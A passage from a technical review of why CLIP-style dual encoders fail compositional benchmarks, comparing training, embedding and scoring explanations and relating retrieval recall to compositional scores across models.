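The made-up item has $h=0.005$, $r=0.015$ and $c=0$. The model scores the true pairing higher, but image 1's advantage is three times as large, so Group fails. If $h$ were −0.005, the model would score the wrong pairing higher and Group would also fail, so a low Group score can't distinguish the two cases.

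A bag-of-words model gives two captions with swapped colours the same score, so both $h$ and $c$ are zero. If tiny random differences break the ties, the model passes Text about 25% of the time and matching about 50% of the time. But if one image fits the shared words even slightly better than the other, that advantage exceeds the random differences, and the model fails Group on that item. Its Group score can therefore be close to zero even though the model prefers neither assignment. CompoSET's paper says that such a model would score at chance on swaps, which is true of Text and matching but generally not of Group.

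Items in which an object disappears probably show the same effect. The short caption for the image without the object is a phrase such as "no jar". Both captions name the jar, so a model that matches named objects to the image scores both captions higher with the picture that contains the jar. None of the 14 models with published scores by edit type exceeds 2.9% on these items, although dual encoders are usually good at recognising whether an object is present.

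The paper gives this sort of explanation for What'sUp, where CLIP tends to pick the same preposition whatever the photograph shows. CLIP picks the right caption for 92.2% of photographs of one object on another, but for only 22.3% of photographs of one object under another. Over all the prepositions, 51.2% of its single choices are right, which is close to chance, and its Group score is 1.2%. In the breakdown above, a fixed preference for one preposition is a large $c$.

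CompoSET's broader finding of weak performance is better supported. Its best Text score is 24.5%, so mean-erasure would raise no model's Group score above 24.5%, and random scores would then pass 25% of the time. The best Image score is 29.6%, a little above chance. The encoders therefore make few of these distinctions reliably, even on tests less strict than Group. But a model can also get a low Text score by scoring one caption much higher than the other for both images. Only the matching score, which the paper doesn't report, would show which assignment the models score higher. A matching score near 50% on the swapped colours would mean that the models do no better than chance, and one clearly below 50% would support the claim that they score the wrong assignment higher.

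## Do the failures come from training, from the embeddings or from the scoring rule?

Researchers have offered three explanations for why dual encoders do badly on composition. Training may never require a model to learn who does what to whom. A single embedding vector may be unable to hold that information. Or the vectors may contain it, but the cosine score may barely reflect it. Each explanation calls for a different fix: new training data, a new kind of representation, or a new way to compare the outputs of existing encoders. The evidence so far points to training and scoring more than to a strict limit on what a vector can hold.

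### Training as retrieval

CLIP learns from batches of $N$ image-caption pairs. The training program calculates the cosine score $s_{jk}$ of every image $j$ with every caption $k$, and then the contrastive loss:

$$L=\tfrac12\left(L_{\text{image}}+L_{\text{text}}\right),$$

$$L_{\text{image}}=-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)},\qquad L_{\text{text}}=-\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{kk}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{jk}/\tau)}.$$

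The learned parameter $\tau$ sets how much a difference in score counts. $L_{\text{image}}$ treats each image as a query and the captions in the batch as the candidates, and $L_{\text{text}}$ does the reverse. The loss is low when every match scores well above the other candidates, so CLIP is trained on image-text retrieval with pools of about 32,000 pairs. As in the Flickr30K and COCO tests, word order therefore matters only if the candidates include a caption with the same words in a different order.

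Suppose one image in a thousand has a rearranged copy of its caption in the batch, and a bag-of-words model separates all other pairs perfectly. Each such image adds log 2, or 0.69, to the sum in $L_{\text{image}}$, and the others add nothing. The average is 0.0007, which is the most that learning word order could lower this part of the loss.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that ignoring order is a shortcut, meaning that a model can succeed at the training task this way without learning the ability the task was meant to teach. Their evidence is the shuffled-retrieval experiment, which used COCO and Flickr30K rather than CLIP's training data. Their argument also covers only what a model must learn to achieve a low loss, and a model may learn more than that.

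Their fine-tuning results are more direct evidence. Ordinary contrastive training on COCO raised CLIP's text-to-image R@1 on COCO from 30% to 42%, but lowered its accuracy at recognising the intact caption in the COCO word-order task from 46% to 36%.

### NegCLIP adds the missing competitors

If the training batches lack competing captions with rearranged words, an obvious remedy is to add some. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did this when they fine-tuned the small CLIP model on COCO to make NegCLIP.

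1. A language-processing program swaps two elements of each caption, such as two nouns, adjectives or verb phrases. "The horse is eating the grass and the zebra is drinking the water" can become "The zebra is eating the grass and the horse is drinking the water".
2. CLIP finds the three most similar images for each training image. The program adds one of them to the batch, with its true caption and a swapped caption.
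3. Each image now has to pick its caption from $2N$ candidates, of which $N$ are true captions and $N$ are swapped ones. The sum in the denominator of $L_{\text{image}}$ therefore runs to $2N$.
4. $L_{\text{text}}$ still uses only the true captions as queries, because a swapped caption has no matching image.

The table compares NegCLIP with the original model and with ordinary fine-tuning on COCO. All figures are percentages.

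| Test | CLIP | Ordinary fine-tuning | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 59 | 63 | 81 |
| Attributes | 62 | 65 | 71 |
| Word order, COCO | 46 | 36 | 86 |
| Word order, Flickr30K | 59 | 50 | 91 |
| Text-to-image R@1, COCO | 30 | 42 | 41 |
| Image-to-text R@1, COCO | 50 | 59 | 56 |

The paper's text reports a gain on relations from 63% to 81%, but its results table gives 63% for ordinary fine-tuning and 59% for the original CLIP.

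Both models were fine-tuned on COCO, so the 50-point difference on COCO word order must come mainly from the added captions and images. This supports the view that the failures come from training, but the swaps used in training closely resemble those in ARO's relation and word-order items.

The results for individual relations suggest that NegCLIP partly learned which sentences sound plausible. Its accuracy rises from 47% to 99% on "wearing" and from 71% to 98% on "riding", where the swapped caption is usually absurd. On "to the left of" and "to the right of", where both orders are plausible, it stays at 50%. On "behind", it falls from 56% to 29%. The reported 81% is an average over relations, which understates the failure on left and right. Those two relations are so common in the test that NegCLIP's accuracy over all items can't be higher than about 68%.

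This fits later findings that most of the gain from training with swapped negatives disappears on SugarCrepe, and that such training can teach models to reject hard positives.

### Can one vector hold a whole scene?

*Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song et al., 2025) argues that better training can't solve the problem. It claims to prove that no model that compares single vectors by cosine similarity can represent basic content together with binding, spatial relations or negation.

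The proof considers a simplified world with a limited number of clearly distinct objects and one typical image for each. It assumes perfect encoders, which place every image and text at the best possible position if one exists. If even these encoders fail, real ones must fail too. The requirements include:

- **Content:** an image of a car and a ball must score higher with "car" than with "dog". Two images of the same object in different colours must also be closer to each other than to an image of a different object.
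- **Binding:** an image of a red car and a black ball must not have the same vector as one of a black car and a red ball.

Let $i(x)$ be the vector of an image of object $x$. For an image of both $x$ and $y$, Kang and colleagues look for the vector that maximises the similarity to $i(x)$ and $i(y)$ minus the similarity to the vectors of all other objects. They assume that the vectors of all the objects add up to roughly zero, as random directions would. The best vector then points in the direction of $i(x)+i(y)$.

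A colour changes an object's vector slightly, in the direction of the colour word's text vector $t(a)$. For two objects that are equally associated with each colour, the combined vector is

$$i(x_a,y_b)=\frac{(1-\delta)\left(i(x)+i(y)\right)+p\,t(a)+q\,t(b)}{2}=i(x_b,y_a),$$

where $\delta$ is small and $p$ and $q$ are the weights of the two colours. The sum contains the same four terms whichever object has which colour, so the two scenes get the same vector. The order-blind text encoder of Burns and colleagues loses word order for the same reason. Kang and colleagues give separate arguments for spatial relations and negation.

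The proof's weak step is the move from the content requirement to the sum. The content requirement is only that "car" must score higher than "dog", which many vectors satisfy. The proof instead uses the single vector that maximises a particular formula, and that vector cannot also encode binding.

A small example shows that the stated requirements allow one vector to encode both content and binding in a way that cosine similarity can detect. "Car", "ball", "red", "black" and "dog" each have a direction, and a sixth direction encodes the pairing. The red car and black ball are represented by (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.5), and the swapped scene by (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −0.5). If the captions use the same vectors, each image has a cosine similarity of 1.00 with its true caption and 0.88 with the swapped one. Both images score 0.49 with "car" and zero with "dog".

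Real models must do this for many objects and attributes with a few hundred entries per vector, so lack of space could still be a practical problem. CLIP's vectors may also behave much like sums, although the proof doesn't show that they have to.

### Binding survives inside each vector

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested whether CLIP's vectors contain binding information, examining images and captions separately. They used computer-generated scenes with two coloured objects and trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a vector's entries. One probe, for example, predicted the colour of the cube from the image's vector alone. The test scenes combined coloured objects in ways absent from the probe's training data.

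They then tried to make this information usable for matching. They left both encoders unchanged and multiplied each text vector $t$ by a learned matrix $A$, which gives the score

$$s(v,t)=v\cdot(At).$$

They trained the matrix with the contrastive loss and with swapped captions. The table gives accuracy in percent for simple shapes (CLEVR) and coloured animals (PUG:SPARE). In the last two columns, the model chooses between the true caption and one with the colours swapped.

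| Scenes | Probe on image vector | Probe on text vector | CLIP's caption choice | Caption choice with matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96 | 100 | 58 | 95 |
| PUG:SPARE | 95 | 100 | 50 | 94 |

If an embedding contained only the colours in the scene, and not which object had which, the probe would have to guess between two colours. It would be right 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE and about 56% on CLEVR, where both objects sometimes have the same colour. This is a better baseline than the 12.5% from guessing among all eight colours, and the probes still score far above it. Accuracy falls from about 90% to 60% in images with more objects, so embeddings of crowded scenes lose some of the information about which colour belongs to which object.

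CLIP's vectors therefore contain binding information that the ordinary score doesn't use. The repaired score is still a single dot product between one image vector and one text vector, which is hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' claim that re-projecting the vectors can't help. The matrix also helps with spatial relations if the training includes them. When trained on half of the What'sUp data, it reached 54% accuracy on the other half, compared with 31% for CLIP. Training it only on attribute swaps didn't improve accuracy on What'sUp.

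Accuracy was 94.3% when every colour-object pair appeared in training, though in different scenes from the test. But when Koishigarina and colleagues kept some pairs, such as brown cubes, out of training, accuracy on those pairs was only 1.29%. The matrix may have learned each pair as a unit, rather than a general rule for attaching a colour to an object.

The experiment also supports the training explanation. When its training batches included swapped captions, a matrix trained on COCO scored 82% on ARO's relations and 81% on COCO word order. Without them it scored 59% and 32%, although its COCO R@1 was 41% either way. The swapped captions made no difference on CLEVR, which has only 192 combinations of two coloured shapes, so ordinary batches probably often contained the rearranged scenes already.

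### Comparing regions with phrases

A third group of methods keeps the encoders and replaces the single comparison. In *Revisiting Compositionality in Dual-Encoder Vision-Language Models*, Miranda, Salaberria and colleagues (2026) built BISCOR-CTRL, a controlled test that uses computer-generated scenes. Each item has two renderings of the same scene and a caption for each. The two versions differ only in which object has which colour, size or material, or in how many of each object there are.

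Their diagnostic method splits the comparison into parts:

1. Cut the image into overlapping regions of several sizes.
2. Split the caption into phrases, such as "black cat" and "white dog", and also keep the full caption.
3. Encode every region and phrase with the unchanged encoders.
4. Find the best-matching region for each phrase and average these scores.

The table gives Group scores in percent, for which chance is 16.7%.

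| Model and scoring | All | Colour | Size | Material | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, cosine | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| CLIP, regions and phrases | 24.9 | 76.5 | 4.7 | 15.7 | 2.5 |
| Largest SigLIP 2, cosine | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Largest SigLIP 2, regions and phrases | 56.4 | 96.2 | 18.1 | 91.7 | 19.7 |

The phrases came from the scene annotations, but an ordinary language parser gave CLIP almost the same average, 25.5%.

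The gain for colour is large because the model doesn't have to bind the colour to the right object when a region contains only one. If the region contains just the cat, the model only has to recognise a black cat. The gain for size is much smaller, probably because "large" depends on the other objects and because the method enlarges every region to the same dimensions. The method also creates a new vector for each region, so the gains aren't evidence that the vector of the whole image encoded which attribute belonged to which object.

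Miranda and colleagues then trained a small network to match images with captions, using the vectors that the frozen encoders produce for each image patch and each word or part of a word. Trained on COCO, the network raised CLIP's Group score on BISCOR-CTRL from 1.4% to 15.1%. The same network scored 1.2% when it used one overall vector for the image and one for the caption, and NegCLIP scored 1.8%.

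The rise to 15.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score is still below chance. Mean-erasure showed that a Group score can be very low because one image scores higher with both captions, so part of the gain may come from removing that imbalance. The rise from 8.5% to 30.0% for Perception Encoder, a newer dual encoder, is more convincing.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also changes the score. It scores each concept separately and applies "and", "or" and "not" outside the encoders. For "no dog", the score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the estimated probability that the image contains a dog. With this method, an image without the named object outscores one with it 88.7% of the time, compared with 11.2% for CLIP's ordinary score.

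Alshehri and colleagues also split the text vector into a part that reflects the named concepts and a remainder. Giving the remainder more weight raised CLIP's accuracy on "not" from 12% to about 66%, so the vector contains a usable signal, but the concept words outweigh it. For "neither A nor B", the remainder gave higher scores to images that contained the objects, so more weight didn't help. The scoring explanation therefore fits "not" better than "neither". Their method covers only whether one or two concepts are present or absent, not which attribute belongs to which object.

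In *Flow-CLIP*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine a learned matrix like that of Koishigarina and colleagues with a correction from comparing words to image patches. They report that the matrix alone produces much of the improvement on word order, and that training with the patch comparison further improves binding. The correction also introduces some new spatial errors.

### Which explanations are compatible?

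The training and scoring explanations are compatible. If batches seldom contain competitors that rearrange the same objects and attributes, the loss does little to align the binding information in image and text vectors. The cosine score then can't use that information, even though a probe can find it in each vector. A weaker version of the embedding explanation also fits, since a vector may hold the bindings of two objects but lose some in a crowded scene. The results contradict only the strict claim that a single vector can't represent binding.

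Miranda and colleagues varied the training data and the scoring. TROHN-Img is a training set derived from COCO, with altered captions and images generated to match them. The table shows Group scores in percent for BiVLC's swapped captions and for BISCOR-CTRL. PE stands for Perception Encoder.

| Training and scoring | CLIP, BiVLC | CLIP, BISCOR | PE, BiVLC | PE, BISCOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, cosine | 13.7 | 1.4 | 13.4 | 8.5 |
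| Fine-tuned on COCO, cosine | 20.9 | 1.4 | 31.8 | 8.3 |
| Fine-tuned on TROHN-Img, cosine | 27.9 | 1.9 | 43.7 | 9.8 |
| COCO, patches and words | 24.0 | 15.1 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| TROHN-Img, patches and words | 39.0 | 13.2 | 42.9 | 24.0 |

On BiVLC, which uses COCO photographs, the altered training pairs help under either scoring method. The new scoring helps CLIP but makes little difference to Perception Encoder. On BISCOR-CTRL, whose scenes look nothing like COCO's, the altered pairs hardly matter and only the new scoring brings a large gain. Training seems to matter more on familiar kinds of images, and scoring more on unfamiliar ones. But the comparison varies more than the training pairs and the scoring, because fine-tuning updates the encoders, while the patch method freezes them and adds a new network.

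A cleaner experiment would train four models from scratch on the same photographs. Two would use ordinary batches. The other two would use batches in which every image-caption pair appears with a rearranged version whose image and caption also match, so that spotting odd sentences wouldn't help. Within each group, one model would score matches with a single cosine similarity and the other by comparing image patches with words. All four would then be tested on colour-object combinations absent from training.

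If training on rearranged pairs made the cosine model as good as the patch model, training would be the main cause. If the cosine model stayed near chance while the patch model improved, the cause would be either the single vectors or the way the score compares them. Training a flexible scorer on the frozen single vectors could distinguish these two causes. If it recovered the correct pairings, the vectors would contain the information and the cosine score would be losing it. Miranda and colleagues ran a similar test with a network on the overall vectors, which failed, but they trained it on COCO photographs and tested it on computer-generated shapes. Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix succeeded after training on scenes like those in its test.

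## Do better retrieval scores and newer models bring better compositional scores?

Models that retrieve better tend to do better on some compositional tests, but the compositional gains are usually smaller and less regular. When researchers change one part of the training at a time, either score can rise while the other stays the same or falls. Newer dual encoders also improve unevenly. The best generative model tested on CompoSET does much better than any dual encoder, but only by processing each image together with the caption, which is too slow for searching a large collection.

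### Four pretrained models

*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* reports retrieval and compositional scores for CLIP and three later variants of about the same size. The R@1 columns give COCO first and Flickr30K second. Random guessing scores 25% on Winoground Text, 16.7% on Winoground Group and 33.3% on SugarCrepe++.

| Model | Image-to-text R@1 | Text-to-image R@1 | Winoground Text | Winoground Group | SugarCrepe++ |
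|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 56.0 / 85.1 | 35.2 / 64.7 | 28.7 | 8.5 | 60.3 |
| CLIPA | 64.4 / 90.4 | 46.2 / 73.8 | 32.7 | 7.0 | 63.2 |
| EVA-CLIP | 63.7 / 90.5 | 46.8 / 77.3 | 32.7 | 10.2 | 63.3 |
| CLIPS | 73.6 / 95.7 | 54.2 / 82.6 | 36.2 | 12.5 | 71.9 |

EVA-CLIP beats CLIP by 12.6 points on Flickr30K text-to-image retrieval but by only 1.7 points, or seven of 400 items, on Winoground Group. CLIPA beats CLIP by 9.1 points on the same retrieval test but scores 1.5 points lower on Group. Even CLIPS, which ranks the right Flickr30K image first for 82.6% of captions, scores below chance on Group.

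But the Group score makes the link look weaker than it is, because a model can fail it while choosing the right caption for both images. CLIPA has a higher Text score than CLIP but a lower Group score, because its Image score is lower (8.0% against 11.0%). The Text and SugarCrepe++ scores, which compare captions for a fixed image, never fall from one row of the table to the next.

A larger gain in retrieval doesn't always come with a larger compositional gain. EVA-CLIP scores 12.6 points higher than CLIP on Flickr30K recall, but only 3.0 points higher on SugarCrepe++. CLIPS scores 5.3 points higher than EVA-CLIP on Flickr30K recall and 8.6 points higher on SugarCrepe++. Training partly on captions written by a model may have helped CLIPS on both tests. With four models that differ in their training data and methods, we can't tell what caused either gain.

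### The direction of retrieval matters

The same paper gives scores for 11 versions of the small CLIP model, including the original and ten fine-tuned to improve composition. We can calculate rank correlations from these scores. A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the models in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| COCO R@1 | Correlation with SugarCrepe | Correlation with SugarCrepe++ |
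|---|---|---|
| Image-to-text | −0.16 | 0.88 |
| Text-to-image | 0.35 | 0.08 |

If the scores were unrelated, their correlation across 11 independent models would fall between about −0.6 and 0.6 in 95% of cases. Only the correlation between image-to-text retrieval and SugarCrepe++ falls outside that range.

DAC-LLM, which was trained on hard negatives, scores about 14 points higher than CLIP on SugarCrepe. But it scores 45.1% to CLIP's 60.0% on SugarCrepe++, which adds a true caption in different words. On COCO, its image-to-text R@1 is also lower than CLIP's (33.0% vs. 49.5%), while its text-to-image R@1 is higher (36.7% vs. 30.1%). The two lower scores may share a cause. Image-to-text retrieval and SugarCrepe++ both require a model to rank differently worded captions for the same image, so a model that gives low scores to unfamiliar wording can fail both. In text-to-image retrieval the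 caption stays fixed, so a low score for its wording affects all the images alike.

The high correlation may therefore reflect how well the models tolerate rewording more than how well they recognize who does what to whom. The 11 models are also far from independent, since they all start from the same CLIP model and represent only about seven methods. DAC and SVLC each appear twice, and CLIC, the paper's own method, appears three times. Leaving out the two DAC models lowers the correlation from 0.88 to 0.78, so they explain only part of it.

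### A strong correlation and its confound

Kargi and colleagues conclude that retrieval and compositional tests "measure related capabilities", because the models that did best on their compositional benchmarks also retrieved well. They tested retrieval on COCO and on Flickr8k, the 8,000-photograph predecessor of Flickr30K. Across the 17 models with both scores, average R@1 has a rank correlation of 0.92 with average accuracy on the 16 compositional benchmarks. The R@1 average covers both retrieval directions because the paper's direction labels seem to be swapped.

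COCO is an obvious confound, because the retrieval test and several of the compositional benchmarks use its images. The six models that researchers fine-tuned on COCO have the six highest retrieval scores. (Kargi and colleagues list the two DAC models as trained on COCO as well, but the CLIC paper says that they used the web collection CC3M.)

Exposure to COCO doesn't seem to explain the whole correlation. Without those six models and two others whose training may have involved COCO, the correlation among the remaining nine is still 0.83. But several of the nine are related, and they differ in more than compositional ability. One training set might produce a better model overall, which would raise both scores without either ability helping the other.

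### Changing the training one part at a time

Kargi and colleagues avoid most of these problems with an ablation, a comparison that adds or removes parts of a method. They fine-tuned the same CLIP model on the same COCO images and varied the training signal. Ordinary fine-tuning used only the true captions. A second version added wrong captions with altered word order, as in NegCLIP. The full method, CS-CLIP, also taught the model to prefer short true phrases to slightly altered false ones. All figures are percentages.

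| Model | Average R@1, both directions | 16 compositional benchmarks | Half-truth test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.0 | 52.1 | 34.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 64.2 | 52.8 | 43.8 |
| Wrong captions added | 59.3 | 55.3 | 53.8 |
| CS-CLIP | 64.3 | 57.8 | 76.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raises recall by about ten points and the compositional average by less than one. It helps somewhat with half-truths (captions that add a false detail to a true description), but the model still scores below the 50% expected from guessing. Adding wrong captions to the training data then raises the compositional score by 2.5 points and lowers recall by about five. CS-CLIP does better than ordinary fine-tuning on both kinds of compositional test, with almost identical recall.

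In Kargi and colleagues' ablation, ordinary fine-tuning on COCO produces almost all of CS-CLIP's gain in recall. The ablation therefore doesn't support their claim, based on comparing CS-CLIP with the original CLIP, that its compositional improvements "directly benefit retrieval tasks". The compositional training seems to have avoided the usual loss in retrieval rather than brought a gain.

The CLIC experiments show much the same pattern without COCO training. CLIC joins two unrelated photographs into one picture and combines their captions. It then makes a false caption by swapping a word from one caption with a word of the same type from the other, and uses it alongside four differently worded true captions. Training updates only the text encoder and alternates between these joined pictures and ordinary image-caption pairs. For the results in the table, the researchers trained on about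 a million web images with detailed machine-written captions. The table gives R@5 on COCO and accuracy on two groups of SugarCrepe++ items, in percent.

| Model | Image-to-text R@5 | Text-to-image R@5 | Replacements | Swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.1 | 54.6 | 69.5 | 45.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.4 | 60.4 | 69.6 | 49.8 |
| CLIC on joined pictures only, one loss term omitted | 61.3 | 54.8 | 74.2 | 59.0 |
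| Full CLIC | 75.9 | 60.0 | 75.6 | 61.1 |

The whole gain in recall again comes from ordinary fine-tuning. Training only on joined pictures improves accuracy on swaps by 13 points over CLIP but lowers image-to-text R@5 by 13 points. Adding ordinary pairs back restores the recall and keeps the compositional gain. One dual encoder can therefore have both abilities, but a large improvement in composition doesn't necessarily raise COCO recall.

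Miranda and colleagues report that fine-tuning improves "in-domain retrieval", by which they mean scores on SugarCrepe and BiVLC, not COCO recall. Ordinary fine-tuning on COCO raised CLIP's overall BiVLC Group score from 36.8% to 47.5% but did not improve its results on the team's computer-generated scenes, so even progress on one compositional test may not carry over to another.

### What R@1 picks up beyond the general scene

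This doesn't mean that R@1 measures only whether a picture shows the right sort of scene. Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 22 retrieval models in *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*. They kept the models' image-caption scores unchanged but gave each COCO image the caption of a similar image, then calculated recall as if the substitute captions were correct.

The substitutes seldom ranked first, which suggests that the models recognised more than the general scene. For a sample of substitutes that two people both judged wrong for the image, the median R@1, averaged over both directions, was 2.5%, compared with 56.0% for the original captions. R@10 fell less, from 86.0% to 29.6%.

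Part of the fall in R@1 is automatic, because only one caption can be first and the original often held that place. R@10 is less affected because the substitute can stay near the top. The experiment still shows that the models usually rank the true caption above a wrong one from a similar scene. But a caption from another skiing photograph may mention a child, a jump or a red jacket, so a model could rank it lower because of a single word, without identifying who wears the jacket.

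### Newer dual encoders

Weng and colleagues also report recall for some recent models, and *CompoSET* gives Group scores for several of them. The table combines results from the two papers.

The recall figures average both retrieval directions and use only one caption per image, so they aren't comparable with the usual scores. The COCO pool contains half of the 5,000 images in COCO's 2017 validation set. The other columns give Group scores in percent, with chance at 16.7%. Dashes mark missing scores.

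| Model | COCO R@1 | Flickr30K R@1 | Winoground | ColorSwap | BiVLC | What'sUp | CompoSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 43.8 | – | 6.8 | 7.7 | 47.8 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| SigLIP, large | 62.2 | 81.0 | 13.0 | 42.3 | 61.7 | 1.9 | 12.7 |
| SigLIP 2, large | – | 78.4 | 14.0 | 44.3 | 52.8 | 2.3 | 13.6 |
| MetaCLIP 2, huge | – | – | 11.0 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 1.6 | 8.9 |

SigLIP scores much higher than CLIP on both COCO and ColorSwap, which tests whether a model attaches colours to the right objects. It scores no higher on What'sUp, which tests spatial words. SigLIP is also larger, was trained on different data with a different loss, and was tested at a higher image resolution, so better retrieval is only one of many differences between the two models.

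SigLIP and SigLIP 2 make a closer comparison because they have the same size and resolution. SigLIP 2 scores 2.6 points lower on Flickr30K, about one point higher on Winoground and CompoSET, and nine points lower on BiVLC. The confidence intervals overlap for Winoground and CompoSET but not for BiVLC. The newer version is therefore not consistently better at either retrieval or composition.

MetaCLIP 2 doesn't improve much on older models either. An older open version of CLIP of the same size, trained on the LAION-2B web collection, scores 8.4% on CompoSET, close to MetaCLIP 2's 8.9%, and does considerably better on ColorSwap (32.0% against 20.7%) and BiVLC (56.9% against 48.3%).

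Larger models don't reliably score better. On Miranda and colleagues' computer-generated scenes, Perception Encoder's Group score falls from 8.5% for the base version to 3.8% for the giant version. SigLIP 2 scores 4.5% for base and 4.8% for giant. These scores are ambiguous in the same way as other Group scores below chance, but they give no sign that scaling solves the problem.

In this table, only CLIP and SigLIP have both COCO and compositional scores, and only the two SigLIP models have both Flickr30K and compositional scores. A correlation over two points is always perfect, so it can't show whether retrieval and compositional scores are related. A useful study would run the same retrieval and compositional tests on many independently trained models, report each retrieval direction separately, and compare models of similar size and training data. It would also need a more informative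 compositional measure than Group, such as the matching score.

### Embedding models built on generative models

Generative models process the image and the text together, so they might avoid the weaknesses of dual encoders. Some recent retrieval models adapt a generative model to produce one vector per image or text. They keep the fast search of a dual encoder and can draw on what the generative model has learned.

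These models retrieve well. In Weng and colleagues' comparison, the larger version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding scores 65.3% on the same half of COCO, three points above SigLIP, and 80.4% on Flickr30K, half a point below SigLIP. E5-V, another model of this kind, scores 59.3% and 78.9% respectively.

CompoSET tests Jina-embeddings-v4, an embedding model built from a generative model, with a single vector for each image and caption. It scores 8.5% on CompoSET, 5.8% on Winoground and 13.0% on ColorSwap, all below the large SigLIP model. Starting from a generative model was not enough to prevent compositional failures in this case. We can't tell from this result whether the single vector, the training or the cosine score caused the low scores, and Qwen3-VL-Embedding might do better.

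### Generative models that compare pairs directly

CompoSET also tested generative models on 200 of its items. Three commercial models chose between two captions for each image and between two images for each caption. For three models with downloadable weights, the paper measured how probable each caption was given the image. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Right caption for both images | Right image for both captions | Group |
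|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 47.0 | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.5 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.5 | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 36.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 30.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| BLIP-2 | 5.0 | 11.0 | 2.5 |

The best dual encoder reached 13.9% on the full benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores about three times as high but still fails more than half of the items. Its score is based on only 200 items, so the margin of error is plus or minus about seven points.

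Claude Sonnet 4.6 also wrote both captions in each CompoSET item, so it couldn't pick the right one just by recognising its own style. But it may find its own wording easier to interpret than another model would, and the test can't measure how much this helped.

The Group scores of commercial models and dual encoders aren't directly comparable because their chance levels differ. Chance is 16.7% for dual encoders. A commercial model makes four separate choices, and independent guesses would all be right only one time in 16, or 6.3%. Gemini's 12.0% is poor, but it isn't evidence of doing worse than chance.

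Qwen2-VL's Group score of 0.5% reflects the way the test compares probabilities across images, as well as any failure to understand them. One image can make both captions more probable without fitting either of them better, so the model is scored as choosing that image for both captions. When the model chooses between the captions for each image instead, it gets both images right in 36.5% of items, above the 25% expected by chance.

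All three commercial models are older than the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so their scores show what direct comparison could achieve with these three, not the limit for generative models.

### The effect of option order

Asking a model to choose between two options introduces another source of error, because the model may prefer the first or second option regardless of its content. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76.5% at choosing images when the correct image came first and 30.0% when it came second. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned towards the second option.

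A model that always chose the first image would score 100% in one order and 0% in the other. The gap of 46.5 points means that Gemini's result changed with the order on at least 46.5% of the items. CompoSET therefore made every request twice, with the options in both orders, and averaged the results. Averaging stops a model from gaining an advantage when the correct answer is in its preferred position, but it doesn't remove the preference, so a model with a strong preference can still lose points on pairs that it could tell apart if asked in another way.

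### Why a generative model can't replace the index

A dual encoder's image vectors don't depend on the caption, so a program can index them in advance and quickly compare each new caption with all of them.

A generative model that judges an image and a caption together can't compute its answer until it has the caption. Finding the best of 5,000 COCO images by comparing two at a time and eliminating the loser would take 4,999 requests for every new caption, or 9,998 if each pair is shown in both orders.

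CompoSET sent eight requests per item to each of three commercial models for 200 items, a total of 4,800 requests, for about $10. At that average price, a single-order knockout over the COCO images would cost roughly $10 per caption, or about $260,000 for all 25,010 test captions. Cheaper models would lower the cost, but the number of requests would still grow with the size of the collection.

A two-stage search like that of Zhan and colleagues, in which a slower model rechecks only a shortlist of top candidates, is quite well suited to correcting compositional errors. If the dual encoder can't distinguish "a red tin next to a blue bottle" from the same scene with the colours swapped, it will probably rank both pictures highly, and the slower model can then choose between them. The method fails if the shortlist leaves out the right image, which is more likely when the collection contains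 many pictures with the same objects and setting.
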